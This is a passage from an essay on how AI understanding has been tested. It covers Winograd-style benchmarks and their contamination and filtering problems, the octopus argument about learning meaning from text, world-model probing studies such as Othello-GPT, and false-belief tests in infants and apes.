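Another explanation was contamination, the presence of test items or similar sentences in a model's training data. Critics have made the same complaint about theory-of-mind tests. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, found related sentences in RoBERTa's training data for 252 of the 273 questions. RoBERTa answered 91.7% of those questions correctly and 85.7% of the others, though there were only 21 others.

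An exact copy of a schema doesn't reveal the answer, however, because the pronoun is still ambiguous. Emami and colleagues found that models benefited more from sentences like "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy", where the pronoun's gender shows who was heavy. A model that uses this sentence to work out why a man couldn't lift his son has arguably learned something about lifting. That doesn't seem like cheating, since people also learn from examples.

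### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, tried to repair the test by making it much larger and filtering it automatically. Paid online workers wrote the sentence pairs. Other workers checked them, and about 53,000 questions survived. The filter then worked as follows:

1. RoBERTa, after training on 6,000 of the questions, turns each of the others into a list of numbers.
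2. Sixty-four simple classifiers each learn to predict the answers from these numbers, using a random sample of 10,000 questions.
3. The filter checks how often the classifiers are right about each question outside their own samples. It removes up to 500 questions that they get right at least 75% of the time.
4. It repeats the last two steps until a round removes fewer than 500.

This left 12,282 questions. People got 94% right, while the best model got 79.1%, even after training on about 41,000 questions of the same kind. MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language* concluded from this that machines don't really understand what they read or write.

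Some of the drop came from the filtering itself, though. Removing the questions that are easy for a machine will lower machines' scores, whatever made those questions easy. Emami and colleagues point out that such a filter may make a test hard only for the model used to build it, and later models did catch up. GPT-3 scored 77.7% without training on the task, and UNICORN, a trained model, reached about 91% in 2021. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 after seeing only a few examples.

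WinoGrande also broke the original rules more often than the test it was meant to fix. Kocijan and colleagues count 56% of the questions left after filtering as missing their paired question. In one question, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the reader must say who had terrible nerves. The reader can again answer by word association, linking "anxiety" to "nerves". Other questions are hard to follow.

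Elazar and colleagues nevertheless thought WinoGrande was the better measure. They didn't train the models on the task, and tested them by having them fill in the word that differs between the twin sentences. The best model got 58% of the original pairs right but only 21% of the WinoGrande pairs, which is below chance. They concluded that the models had learned little common sense from ordinary text. They acknowledged that WinoGrande's sentences are less natural, which might account for some of the difference.

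A more recent attempt has a similar problem. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, paraphrased WinoGrande questions so that the missing word came last, and every model they tested did worse. The largest LLaMA 2 model's score fell from 78% to 70%. Memorisation seems to explain little of the drop, since one model's training data contained only 22 of the 1,267 questions and that model did not do significantly better on them. But the new wording required a new method of scoring, and Gevers and colleagues suggest that this could explain the drop.

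### What the defeat showed

Davis and Morgenstern, writing with Kocijan and two others, concluded that the challenge had met its goals of being easy for people and easy to grade, but had failed as a test of common sense. They wrote that they had wrongly assumed a machine must resolve pronouns the way people seem to. Browning and LeCun (2023), in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, trace the belief that resolving ambiguous sentences depends on common sense back to the 1950s.

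In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis, warning that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without addressing understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. In May 2019 a system built by Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5% accuracy.

Finding the 37 faulty questions was a genuine correction, because they broke a condition the designers had published years earlier, and anyone could check the questions against it. But the right correction is to remove those questions and rescore the test, and doing so barely changed RoBERTa's score. So the faulty questions do not show that the test never measured understanding.

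Kocijan and colleagues have a better argument for that conclusion. They argue that models pass the test, the same models lack common sense, and therefore passing does not require common sense. Davis's argument about Deep Blue had the same form, and it was convincing because the machine that won at chess could not say what checkmate was. The evidence that these language models lack common sense is more mixed. Kocijan and colleagues cite nonsensical answers from language models, but also mistakes by speech transcription, computer vision and robots, which are not the systems that passed. And a model that often makes silly mistakes may still have some common sense. The argument supports the claim that a high score doesn't guarantee reliable common sense, but not the claim that the score is no evidence at all.

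How to judge a model's success also depends on what "Google-proof" means. Most of the original questions meet the condition if it excludes only simple associations between words. But if it excludes everything a system could learn from the statistics of text, no success by a model trained only on text could count, because the model learned everything it knows that way.

Mitchell's essay makes both kinds of objection. She describes a sports car that passes a mail truck because "it" was going faster, which is nearly the racecar sentence that the designers had rejected, and she lists several of WinoGrande's faults. Better questions would answer these objections. But she also holds that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that "a machine exposed only to language cannot gain such an understanding". If she is right, even a perfect score on faultless schemas would not show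 understanding in a model trained only on text. The faults in the schemas do not support her claim, which needs a separate defence that philosophers have tried to give. Mitchell suggests testing instead for the basic grasp of space, time and objects that some cognitive scientists think infants are born with.

### The five questions

The main objections came early. The designers themselves warned about word statistics and posted answers, and Hofstadter's email predates every good score.

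The standard for passing is clearer for some of the revised tests than for others. WinoGrande has an obvious pass mark, the 94% that people achieve. Kocijan and colleagues would prefer tasks such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both routinely, but Kocijan and colleagues did not say how well a machine would have to do them to pass.

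Researchers tested people on both the original schemas and WinoGrande, so in this case the critics did not ask machines for more than people can do.

Some of the failures that critics predicted did occur. Early language models did worse when the names were swapped, as one would expect if they relied on associations. In 2013 the researcher Charles Ortiz suggested making systems explain their answers, and by 2022 researchers had found that models that answered correctly often could not pick the right explanation from a list. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) points out that such lists make the questions even harder to write, and that explanations in a system's own words are harder to grade.

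When models passed 90% on WinoGrande, neither Mitchell nor Kocijan and colleagues accepted that this showed common sense. The faults in the questions gave them some reason for doubt. But Sakaguchi and colleagues had already proposed that tests should keep changing as models improve. That is a sensible way to measure progress, but if every pass leads to a harder test, no score can settle whether a machine has common sense.

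## Understanding from text alone: the octopus argument and world models

At a symposium in 2015, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to design the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), what people should conclude if a statistical learning system passed it. She replied, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay that recounts the exchange, calls her reply prescient but adds that anyone who always answered this way would be closed to all evidence. According to two well-known arguments, some machines lack understanding because of how they work or how they learned, whatever their test scores. Either argument offers a reason to answer as Morgenstern did before any machine has passed.

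In 1980, Searle proposed the Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce fluent answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and would still understand nothing. The Chinese room is supposed to rule out understanding through any kind of symbol manipulation, whereas Block's look-up table rules out only one design. No test result can count against the Chinese room argument, because it already assumes perfect answers.

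### The octopus

The newer argument concerns learning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form, which is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which connects form to something outside language. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers use language to achieve. M contains every pair (e, i) in which the expression e can evoke the intent i. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. They illustrate the difficulty of learning M from text with a story:

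1. A and B, who both speak English, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable.
2. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mainly social and the replies only have to be coherent.
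4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so O sends the kind of praise that B used to send. A may accept it, but only because A supplies the meaning.
5. A bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot help, and A would notice the deception if the bear did not get there first.

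The argument behind the story is that a system trained only on text cannot learn the relation M between expressions and the intents behind them, however much text it receives, because text contains only the expressions. The disputed step is the inference that a system cannot learn the relation if it never receives the intents. What people write depends partly on what the world is like, so their text might carry enough information to reconstruct a good deal of that world.

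Bender and Koller anticipated this reply with two stricter examples. In one, a model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without seeing their output, and must then run a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that both tests are ridiculous, and unfair because of what the training data leave out, but say this is the point.

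### The bear and the sum

Part of Bender and Koller's argument could be tested because, unlike Searle, they did not grant the machine perfect performance. In December 2019 they asked GPT-2 for help with the bear, and one of its five answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They attributed the bad advice to the fact that GPT-2 did not know what the sentences meant. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

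OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, shortly before Bender and Koller's paper came out. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on the model. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that GPT-3 answered the arithmetic questions correctly and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. According to the essay, this does not answer Bender and Koller, because their examples were "illustrative, not diagnostic". Bender said in an online discussion of the paper that the thought experiment was meant to show what was missing from O's input, not when O could fool A. The bear example was supposed to show B's ability to cope with something new, which is different from roughly recalling park-service advice. Branwen's careful prompting also suggested that GPT-3 was still not much help to someone in trouble.

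This is a fair defence of the main thesis, but not of everything in the paper. If bad answers are evidence that a model lacks meaning, good answers must be at least weak evidence the other way. The remark about any pure language model was also a prediction, and GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, refuted it. Language models have since gone much further, reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-3 is still the cleaner counterexample, because the later models also had other kinds of training.

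The original failures were also weak evidence, because GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a web page that begins "Three plus five equals" may well be a story in which a character gets the sum wrong. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that even an atom-for-atom copy of a human would fail a test of factual accuracy if its task were to predict likely text.

Readers have often mistaken Bender and Koller's claim of principle for a claim about performance. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) found researchers citing their paper as if it had measured the weaknesses of particular models, and in one case citing it to justify a new training technique that still used only form. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads them as saying that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language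 Understanding* (2023) observes that Bender and Koller's definition of understanding excludes systems that deal only with form.

Both readings have some support. Koller said in the discussion of the paper that unrestricted communication would "eventually expose" a learner that had only seen form. No finite series of successes can refute this, because the failure may always come later. Bender and Koller also considered a model that learned to translate accurately from separate texts in two languages. They admitted that this would seem to contradict their thesis, but said the "perhaps surprising consequence" would be that accurate translation does not require understanding. They announced this revision before any machine had made it necessary, so they did not move the goalposts after the event, but it also shows that a success could have done little to change their conclusion.

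Bender has kept to the argument. In the slides for her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she restates the octopus case unchanged and adds that "the meaning is not in the text". People use their knowledge of the language to work out what the words conventionally mean, then reason about what the speaker intends. She also objects to defenders who compare language models with deafblind people, citing a 2026 comment in Nature as a recent example. In a January 2026 article, she called claims of general natural language understanding unsupported.

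Some of Bender's public remarks go beyond the 2020 argument. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes her as telling an audience that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and comparing it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. This is a reasonable description of a model like GPT-3 if "by chance" means that training rewards likely text rather than truth, but the arithmetic results show that it is false if it means that the model is as unreliable as the toy.

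The argument also covers fewer systems than it used to. Bender and Koller wrote that a model might learn meaning to the extent that its training included something besides form, such as images or interaction. Many current models learn from images and sound. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues add that when a model deletes a file and then can't open it, it gets feedback from the world on its use of "file" and "delete". They caution that this feedback arrives mostly as text, and they know of no test of whether it changes a model's internal representations.

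### Whether text carries enough of the world

One reply to the argument rejects its definition of meaning. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives a prime number or a quark, for example. Text is a good source for such relations. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that words must refer to things, but think a speaker can inherit reference from a community. People today can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, and a model trained on what people have written might do so in the same way. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that the case against learning from text amounts to dualism. That seems too strong, since Bender and Koller require a connection to the physical and social world, not an immaterial mind.

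Other replies dispute what text leaves out without challenging the definition. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus story is most persuasive if a representation can be about something only through causal or informational contact. A match in structure might be another way for a model's representations to be about the world, if the relations among them match the relations among things in the world, as the distances on a map match those on the ground.

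Studies have found some matches between what models learn from text and how the world is structured or perceived. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two of them. In a 2021 study, text-only models arranged colour words much as human vision arranges colours. In a 2022 study, GPT-3 saw a few examples of direction words such as "left" or "north" in a grid described in text. It then correctly used direction words that were not in the examples, even when the experimenters rotated the grid. It failed when they scrambled the directions, as one would expect if it relied on the structure of space. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one can map language models' word representations onto vision models' representations precisely enough to retrieve the right visual concept from text alone.

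That last result comes close to passing the photograph test, which Bender and Koller thought impossible to pass. But what it shows depends on how the mapping is obtained. If the mapping comes from examples that pair words with pictures, those pairs supply the connection that the octopus lacked, and the result supports only the weaker conclusion that text-only training leaves little to add.

Van Duijn and colleagues report that models trained on both images and text have struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and that a 2026 study still found many of these problems. If lack of perception were the main problem, adding images should largely solve it. Either text-only models lack something more important than perception, or pairing pictures with captions is a poor substitute for perception.

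The question remains unsettled. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Othello-GPT

Behaviour alone is unlikely to settle the question, for the reason Block gave. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that repeating that a model merely predicts the next word doesn't help either, since this describes what the model does without explaining how. Keller and Eisenmann likewise deny that a simple training objective implies mere memorisation. Researchers have therefore looked for a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes.

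The best-known example involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole position. Van Duijn and colleagues recount what Kenneth Li and colleagues did in a study published in 2023:

1. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board.
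2. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered the state of the full board.
3. They changed the internal activity so that it encoded a different board, for example with one disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board and not on the real one.

The third step is the most important because a probe shows that information is present, not that the system uses it. Millière and Buckner compare a probe to an apparatus that reads the ripples on a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, the apparatus might recover the word, but the pond does not represent it. When changing the internal board changes the moves in the right way, the system is evidently using the information.

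Li and colleagues had used complex, nonlinear probes, which might have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues answered this doubt later in 2023, when they found that much simpler, linear probes worked as well if they classified each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Changing the network's activity along the directions these probes had found again changed its moves. The network had encoded each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, while Li and colleagues had looked for its colour, as a human player would.

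Othello-GPT resembles the octopus in that it saw only strings of symbols, yet it reconstructed something the symbols were about. Bender told TIME that to expect a system to learn what is not in its training data is "expecting magic". Nobody showed the network the board, but the moves in its training data determine the board's state. The octopus argument depends on the assumption that a system cannot learn what it was never shown, and that assumption is false in this case.

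But Bender and Koller have a good answer to a broader conclusion. A list of moves completely determines an Othello position, whereas messages between two islands leave most facts about coconuts open. The moves also express no intent to communicate, so Othello-GPT does not understand anything in their sense. The experiment undermines the claim that a model cannot learn from form what lies behind it, but not their definition of understanding.

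Similar evidence exists for ordinary language models. Researchers have used probes to read the coordinates of cities and the dates of events from Meta's Llama 2. In 2025, researchers found that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, it activated representations of candidate rhyme words before starting the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the line changed.

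### Good routes from an impossible map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) showed that good predictions can be misleading. They trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the models predicted the next turn almost perfectly on any route. When Vafa and colleagues introduced unlikely but possible detours, performance collapsed. They also reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions and found it full of impossible streets and flyovers.

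A driver with a mental map can take a detour because the map covers streets the driver has never used. The models had apparently learned many pieces of local knowledge that were accurate along the usual routes but inconsistent with one another elsewhere, so accuracy on ordinary routes was a poor test of whether they had a map.

The same study included Othello, which helps reconcile the two results. A model trained on randomly generated games passed the tests of coherence, while one trained on human championship games did not. Random games reach a wide range of positions, but champions, like taxi drivers, use only a small part of the possibilities. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that a model recovers the structure of a world only as far as its training data require. This limit is more specific than the one Bender and Koller proposed, because it depends on which cases the text covers rather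 than on something all text lacks.

Two studies from 2025 found a similar pattern. Vafa and colleagues trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted trajectories accurately, but the force laws implicit in them did not carry over to new physics problems as Newton's do. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many separate representations that each handle a narrow pattern of numbers. So GPT-3's successors can add, contrary to what Bender and Koller predicted, but at least some do it without a general procedure. Like McCarthy's complaint about chess programs, this finding indicates where errors should occur but does not show that the answers are worthless. People's quick mental arithmetic may also rest partly on memorised sums and shortcuts.

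Some of the inconsistency shows up in language itself. Another 2025 study found models that correctly defined a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then misapplied it in ways that no person who could define it would. Such failures are evidence against understanding on almost any account of it, but they were found in particular models, and some weaknesses shrink with further training. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Models trained to reason at length do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them.

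### How much a world model must do

People who disagree about whether language models have world models often use different criteria for what counts as one. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a system has a world model if one can decode the state of the world from its internal activity. In the strong sense, the system must also use this representation, which must be coherent and support generalisation to new situations. They think language models mostly have world models in the weak sense, and in the strong sense only where the training data are dense enough. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, a world model is a learned model of how an environment changes, which the system can use to plan. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that models which generate text word by word lack world models in principle.

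The weak sense is surely too weak, because the pond would meet it. It is unclear whether people meet the strong one. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, and he proposed that they had "cognitive maps". People can do the same in a familiar town, but their maps contain systematic errors. In the 1970s psychologists found that people tend to place Reno north-east of San Diego, because Nevada lies east of California, although Reno is to the north-west. Such a map seems to consist of pieces at different scales that do not quite fit together.

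If strict coherence is the criterion, most people probably lack a world model of the western United States. But they can cope when their mental map fails. A driver who meets a closed road can usually find another way, and can notice and correct a contradiction once someone points it out. Vafa and colleagues compared their models with the streets of Manhattan, not with a taxi driver's memory of them. The impossible map is therefore weaker evidence that the models differ from people than their collapse on detours.

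Whether an AI has a coherent world model also depends on what one counts as part of the system. An AI agent can keep a map in a file and consult it, just as a person can carry a street map. The coherent model then belongs to the agent and its file together, and anyone can inspect the file.

### Definitions of machine understanding

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), offer a more exact way to state such disagreements. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask people to specify both. "Does GPT-3.5 understand English syntax?" is therefore a better question than whether language models understand language. The answer then depends on which of two main kinds of account is used. Ability-based accounts define understanding by what the system can do, while model-based accounts define it by what the system has inside.

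Their example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of past observations and gets 83% of a set of questions right. EQUATION computes

d = ½gt²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance and gets 76% right. Someone who takes test scores to constitute understanding could say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who takes scores as indirect evidence could choose EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. The two can agree about every fact and still disagree about this.

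Chen and colleagues allow for further requirements concerning the system's history (such as whether it acquired its abilities through the right connection to the target) and its subjective experience. They do not endorse any one account, and they think several senses of understanding may be legitimate.

Bender and Koller's octopus argument adds a requirement about a model's training history, so a text-only model cannot meet their criterion, whatever it does or contains. A machine with a different training history might meet it. A requirement of subjective experience would be harder to meet, or at least harder to check.

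Researchers also need a way to measure what they define. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that they still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and she recommends adapting those that psychologists use with babies and animals.

### The five questions

Searle's objection is forty years older than GPT-3. Bender and Koller's paper came out a few weeks after GPT-3, but it grew out of an online debate in 2018, and they had tested its examples on GPT-2. Testing language models for a coherent world model is newer, but Tolman had already tested rats on unfamiliar shortcuts.

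Vafa and colleagues set the clearest standard for passing. A model must handle unusual but valid routes, and its predictions must imply a possible map. Bender and Koller say what kind of training a model would need, clearly enough to exclude GPT-3, but they give no score or behaviour that would show when a model with richer training had learned meaning.

People meet the requirement about history by growing up among other people. They are less certain to meet a strict requirement of coherence, and a fair comparison would test human navigators on the same detours and reconstruct their maps the same way.

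"Climbing towards NLU" predicted that a system trained only on text would fail to give useful advice about a bear attack or complete a simple sum. Both predictions did badly, because they described GPT-2 better than language models in general. The suspicion that accurate prediction can conceal a patchwork of inconsistent rules has held up well. Models trained on Manhattan taxi routes and on planetary orbits made accurate predictions without learning a coherent street map or a consistent law of gravity.

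Vafa and colleagues reported both the Othello model that passed their tests and the models that failed. Bender was still making the same argument in 2026, long after GPT-3 had answered the prompts. That is consistent with the claim of principle, which never depended on the prompts, but the prediction about "any pure LM" was plainly wrong.

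## How criteria were revised for animals and infants

Psychologists and biologists who study babies and animals have also had disputes about moving the goalposts, and many of their arguments resemble those about machines playing chess and holding conversations. Melanie Mitchell recommends using these researchers' methods on machines.

In October 1960 Jane Goodall watched chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, strip the leaves off twigs and use them to fish termites out of a nest, according to Washington State University's *Meeting the Chimps*. In the Jane Goodall Institute's *How a Woman Changed the Definition of Man*, Goodall recalls learning at school that the best definition of a human being was "man the tool-maker". Her mentor, the palaeoanthropologist Louis Leakey, responded to her news with the best-known remark from these disputes: "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man,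 or accept chimpanzees as humans."

Goodall's discovery was a good reason to choose the option of redefining "man", which gives up a claim about what sets people apart but still credits chimpanzees with making tools. Redefining "tool" to exclude a stripped twig would deny chimpanzees an ability they had just shown, which is what people object to when they complain of the AI effect. Chimpanzees would count as human only if making tools were what makes someone human, rather than something people thought no other animal did. Disputes about minds are harder to settle because nobody can observe a chimpanzee's beliefs directly, as Goodall observed toolmaking.

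### The origin of the false-belief test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" when they asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because we can use them to predict what others will do. They showed an adult chimpanzee, Sarah, videos of a person with a problem, such as bananas out of reach or a heater that didn't work. Sarah then chose between photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a stick for reaching the bananas. She usually chose correctly, and Premack and Woodruff took this as evidence that she understood what the person was trying to do.

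The philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman replied in the same journal that year. Sarah might have matched a stick to out-of-reach bananas without thinking about anyone's mind. A more general difficulty was that a prediction based on someone's beliefs differs from one based on the facts only when those beliefs are wrong. If Anna correctly thinks her keys are in the drawer, anyone who knows where they are can predict that she will open it without considering what she thinks.

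Harman described an experiment that would use this difference. One chimpanzee watches another see a banana go into one of two pots. While the second chimpanzee is distracted, someone moves the banana to the other pot. If the first chimpanzee expects the second to reach into the original pot, it seems to have some concept of belief.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. The child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it. Each child heard two such stories. None of the three-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

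The false-belief test, in which one must predict what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do, became the standard test of theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe the best-known version, in which Anne moves something that belongs to Sally while Sally is out of the room. Besides predicting what Sally will think or do, the child has to say where the object really is, which shows that they have followed the story. Another common version uses a container with a misleading label, such as a bag marked "chocolate" that holds popcorn, and the child says what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. According to *Actions do not speak louder than words*, decades of research have confirmed that children pass from about the age of four.

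The false-belief test is a good example of a justified revision. Dennett, Bennett and Harman changed the criterion after Sarah had succeeded, but they explained how an animal could succeed without a theory of mind, and they described a situation in which that method would give the wrong answer. They couldn't know who would pass. Three-year-old humans failed the test, a result that someone trying to protect human uniqueness is unlikely to have wanted. It was still possible for a chimpanzee to pass, and psychologists kept trying to find one that did.

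The revised test can still mislead. Hu and colleagues complain that people came to equate passing the Sally-Anne task with having a theory of mind, which is one reason researchers now give it to language models. Failing the task is also ambiguous because it has auxiliary demands, which are abilities it requires besides the one being tested. A three-year-old has to understand a spoken story and resist pointing to where the object really is. Some children may fail because they can't do these things, even if they have a concept of belief.

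### Infants and apes

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tried to remove these demands by measuring how long 15-month-olds looked at a scene. An actor left a toy in one place, and it moved while she was away. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* reports that infants looked longer when she searched in the new place than when she searched where she had left it. If infants look longer at what surprises them, these infants had expected her to act on her false belief. Two years later, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where a mistaken person was about to reach.

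These results would more than halve the age at which children first show an understanding of false beliefs. Perner, who had helped devise the Maxi story, was among the sceptics. He and Ted Ruffman suggested that infants might simply have learned that people look for things where they last saw them.

Southgate's result then proved hard to repeat. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to replicate it with 48 two- and three-year-olds and again with 78 25-month-olds. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, showed the original films to 160 toddlers in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. Only about half of the toddlers looked towards the place where the person was about to reach, even when they didn't need to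 consider what the person believed. If the films don't make toddlers anticipate an action at all, they can't show whether toddlers take false beliefs into account, so the failure gives more reason to doubt the method than to doubt the toddlers' ability.

A large group of laboratories then ran a simpler test that did not involve false beliefs. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), including Baillargeon, compared responses to a person who knew a fact and a person who didn't. The glances of 703 adults differed between the two cases. Those of 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ as predicted, although toddlers had anticipated simple actions in pilot studies. The researchers leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or the task concealed it. None of these studies repeated Onishi and Baillargeon's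 experiment, which measured surprise rather than anticipation, but they make the early age much less certain.

Apes took longer to pass false-belief tests. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of work and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but none that they understand false beliefs, despite several apparently valid attempts to test for it. The review drew this conclusion "for the moment", and in 2016 both researchers co-wrote a study, led by Christopher Krupenye and Fumihiro Kano, that changed that conclusion.

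Krupenye and colleagues adapted Southgate's method by making films that apes would want to watch. Someone in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while a person watched. After the person left, the costumed figure moved to the other haystack and then left altogether. When the person came back with a stick, most of the chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where the person had last seen the figure. They couldn't have been looking for the figure, because it had gone. But the study relied on anticipatory looks, which soon proved unreliable as evidence in toddlers.

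### Minds or behaviour

Another objection would apply even if all these results were reliable. A low-ranking chimpanzee tends to take food that a dominant rival couldn't see. This suggests that it knows what the rival has seen, but it might only have learned to avoid food that a rival has faced. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk made this kind of objection in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003). They suggest that people can't help imagining the chimpanzee's mind as like their own, which would be a form of the ELIZA effect.

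An animal never observes a belief, so it predicts behaviour from circumstances it does observe, such as who was present when the food moved. A mind-reader infers a belief from the circumstances and then behaviour from the belief, while a behaviour-reader predicts behaviour directly from a rule, such as that others search where they last faced the food. Both methods lead to the same prediction wherever the animal has had the chance to learn such a rule. Harman's experiment can distinguish someone who considers beliefs from someone who considers only where the banana is, but not from someone who uses this rule.

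Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, concluded that research on primates had made no substantial progress since Premack and Woodruff, and proposed an experiment to advance it. Chimpanzees would first wear two kinds of goggles, one opaque and one see-through, with rims of different colours. Researchers would then test whether the chimpanzees respond differently to people wearing each kind. Because the chimpanzees would never have watched anyone behave in these goggles, they couldn't have learned a rule from watching and could only draw on their own experience of seeing or not seeing.

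*A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes a similar test that Atsushi Senju and colleagues later ran on 18-month-olds. Some infants wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore one that looked identical but was see-through. They all then watched an actor put on the same kind of blindfold while a puppet took away a hidden object. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold expected the actor to act on a false belief. Kano and colleagues found much the same in great apes in 2019, using a barrier that some of the apes had learned was see-through.

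Both groups of infants saw the same events, so the actor's behaviour can't explain why their expectations differed. A sceptic could still say that the infants had learned from their own experience that whoever wears this blindfold loses track of objects, and had applied that rule to the actor. But applying that rule is very close to realising that the actor can't see. A sceptic who redescribes every successful prediction as a rule about behaviour sets a standard that nobody could meet, including human adults, who also have only circumstances and behaviour to go on. Psychologists disagree about how adults make these predictions. Hu and colleagues list a theory-like model of other people, a simulation of one's own decisions, and a direct link from visible features to mental states, which sounds much like behaviour-reading.

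An experiment can answer the claim that apes or infants rely on rules they learned by watching others, but not the claim that they must be using some rule. Even the answer to the first claim is provisional, because the Senju and Kano experiments both relied on anticipatory looks.

### A fish in the mirror

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror test in 1970. He gave chimpanzees a mirror for several days, until they stopped threatening their reflections and began using the mirror to pick food from their teeth. Then he anaesthetised them and put red dye on their eyebrows and ears. When they next looked in the mirror, they touched the dye, but macaques did not. In Quanta Magazine's *A ‘Self-Aware’ Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018), Gallup says the test shows self-awareness, "the ability to become the object of your own attention". He thinks an animal with this ability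 can potentially recognise that others have minds too.

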